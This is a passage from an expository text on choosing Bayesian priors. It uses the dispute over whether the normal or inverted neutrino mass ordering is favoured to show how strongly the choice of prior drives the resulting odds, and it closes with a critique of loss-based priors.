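Restricting a prior with a single fact can also add more information than the analyst intended. Suppose the engineer is sure only that the prior mean of the failure rate is 0.01. The restricted prior is then proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}e^{-50.5\,\theta}$, which behaves like half a failure in 50 trials. After 0 failures in 20 trials, the posterior mean is 0.007, lower than under the informative prior worth 100 trials. Bernardo reasonably treats restricted priors as a method of elicitation, but someone still has to justify the numbers used in the restriction.

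Another compromise is to use an informative prior for some parameters and a reference prior for the others. The particle physicists did this when they had good information about the background but little about the signal. Sun and Berger worked out the theory in 1998.

An informative prior can help a lot even when it adds no information about the quantity of interest. With two readings of 9 and 11 and the prior $1/\sigma$, the 95% interval for the true value was $10\pm12.7$, which is wide because two readings give little information about the size of the instrument's errors. Suppose the laboratory has also measured a standard of known length 20 times with the same instrument, with an average squared error of 2. That record gives a prior for $\sigma$ with 20 degrees of freedom. Combined with a constant prior for the true value, it gives the interval $10\pm2.1$. This result doesn't depend on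 anyone's opinion about the length, so a sceptical reader can accept it.

### The ordering of the neutrino masses

A dispute about neutrino masses shows how the choice of prior can determine the answer when data are too weak to settle a question. Oscillation experiments, which observe neutrinos changing type as they travel, measure differences between the squares of the three masses but not the masses themselves. Two arrangements fit these measurements. The normal ordering has two light neutrinos of similar mass and a heavier one, while the inverted ordering has two heavier neutrinos of similar mass and a lighter one. The sum of the three masses must be at least about 0.06 electronvolts (eV) in the normal ordering and 0.10 eV in the inverted one. Observations of how galaxies cluster put the sum below about 0.12 or 0.13 eV with 95% probability, only slightly above the inverted minimum.

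Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, obtained odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering. They assumed that the logarithms of the three masses come from a common normal distribution with unknown centre and spread. This prior makes it unlikely that two masses are nearly equal. It therefore favours the normal ordering, in which the two lighter masses can differ by any factor, over the inverted ordering, in which the two heavier masses, both near 0.05 eV, must agree to within about 1.5%.

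In Simpson and colleagues' paper, the odds for the normal ordering of neutrino masses depend strongly on the prior. With a fixed uniform prior on the logarithms of the masses, the oscillation data alone favour the normal ordering by about 32 to 1. When the data determine the prior's centre and spread, the odds from oscillations fall to 2.6 to 1, and the cosmological limit then raises them to 42 to 1. A different prior on the spread, which favours more similar masses, lowers the odds from 53 to 33 for a limit of 0.12 eV, and from 31 to 17 for a limit of 0.15 eV.

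*Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"* (2017) replied within weeks that the evidence was "almost entirely driven by the adopted prior". Heavens and Sellentin (2018), in *Objective Bayesian analysis of neutrino masses and hierarchy*, then derived a reference prior. The experiments measure two differences of squared masses and the sum of the masses, each with a nearly normal error that hardly depends on the true value. The reference prior is therefore constant in these three quantities. Changing variables to the masses $m_L\le m_M\le m_H$ gives

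$$\pi(m_L,m_M,m_H)\;\propto\;m_Lm_M+m_Lm_H+m_Mm_H .$$

The order of the parameters makes no difference because the measurements are independent and each informs a different quantity. Both mass orderings use the same prior function over the same range of masses, up to 0.5 eV, so its arbitrary constant cancels in the Bayes factor.

The odds then reduce to a short calculation. Heavens and Sellentin describe the cosmological data by a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation 0.06 eV. Under a constant prior for the sum, each ordering scores the area of this curve beyond its smallest possible sum. The areas are 0.32 for the normal ordering and 0.095 for the inverted one, a ratio of 3.4. The oscillation data fit the normal ordering slightly better, which adds a factor of 1.5 and gives odds of 5.1 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.07 eV, the odds fall to 4.0. Heavens and Sellentin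 call this inconclusive. Their review of earlier work allows a comparison:

| Prior | Odds for the normal ordering |
|---|---|
| Uniform in the lightest mass | 1.5 |
| Uniform in the sum of the masses | 1.8 or 3.3, depending on the limit on the sum |
| Reference prior | 5.1 |
| Logarithms from a common normal distribution | 42 |

The data sets differ a little, but not enough to explain a range from 1.5 to 42.

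Simpson and colleagues called their logarithmic prior minimally informative and cited the theorem of Clarke and Barron, but that theorem is about the prior derived from the Fisher information. As Heavens and Sellentin note, astronomers often call $1/\theta$ the "Jeffreys prior" whatever the model. Here it differs from the prior derived from the Fisher information. The logarithmic prior is better defended as an informative one. Simpson and colleagues point out that the masses of known particles span many orders of magnitude, and that anyone with a uniform prior would have been repeatedly surprised as surveys failed to detect the neutrinos' mass. A physicist may accept this physical argument, but the odds of 42 to 1 then describe what the data imply for someone who already holds this view.

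The reference prior is also odd because it gives more weight to larger masses and none to the case where all the masses are zero. Heavens and Sellentin explain that it reflects what the experiments could detect. It does not describe which masses are likely, and it would be a strange opinion for a physicist to hold.

More data have since reduced the disagreement. *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* (2022) found decisive evidence for the normal ordering under both priors. Under the reference prior, cosmology provides only part of that evidence. If the limit on the sum is 0.089 eV, the ratio of the two areas is only about 7, so most of the rest must come from the better fit to the oscillation data. *From Evidence to Evident* (2026) reports decisive evidence from cosmology.

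The inverted ordering would have been harder to establish. If it were true, better measurements of the sum would leave the odds near 1 to 1, because the normal ordering can produce the same sum with a larger lightest mass. If the normal ordering is true and the lightest mass is negligible, Heavens and Sellentin forecast odds above 148 to 1 for the normal ordering once the error on the sum falls below 0.025 eV. However, their formula gives only about 14 to 1 at that error, and exceeds 148 to 1 only once the error falls to about 0.016 eV.

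### Other formal rules

The reference prior is one of several priors derived from the model by a mathematical rule. Others, covered in earlier sections, are the right-Haar priors based on symmetry, Zellner's maximal data information prior, and priors chosen to give intervals accurate coverage. Penalised complexity priors are more like weakly informative priors, because they pull a flexible model towards a simpler one at a rate that the analyst sets.

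Loss-based priors weight each parameter value by what an analyst would lose by leaving it out. Villa (2026), in *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces*, reviews the original version, which applies to discrete parameters. If the true value $\theta$ is left out, the analyst will end up with the remaining value whose model is closest to the true one. The loss $u(\theta)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of that model from the true one, and the prior is proportional to $e^{u(\theta)}-1$.

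Suppose a coin's probability of heads must be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9, and the loss is calculated for a single toss. Leaving out either 0.5 or 0.6 loses little information because the other is close to it, but neither is close to 0.9. The loss-based prior therefore gives the three values probabilities of about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.86. The reference prior gives each of them one third, regardless of how close they are. The loss-based prior does account for closeness, but few people would want to start an analysis 86% sure that a coin is heavily biased.

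With a continuous parameter, leaving out one value causes no loss, because other values lie arbitrarily close to it. Villa therefore removes a small neighbourhood around each value. He states that the result in one dimension is the Jeffreys prior, but this does not follow from his definition. The loss from removing an interval of fixed half-width $\delta$ is about $\tfrac12 I(\theta)\,\delta^2$, so the rule gives a prior proportional to the Fisher information $I(\theta)$, whereas the Jeffreys prior is proportional to its square root. For a success rate, the rule gives Haldane's prior.

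The argument works if every neighbourhood instead extends the same number of standard errors. Removing any neighbourhood then causes the same loss, so each should get the same prior probability. Spreading probability evenly over lengths measured in standard errors gives the Jeffreys prior.

When a model has several parameters, the prior depends on the shape the analyst chooses for the neighbourhood. Villa suggests using the shape to distinguish the quantity of interest from nuisance parameters, or to give less weight to regions where the data barely identify the parameters. He presents the method as a complement to reference priors and does not expect it to improve squared error or coverage in the normal model.
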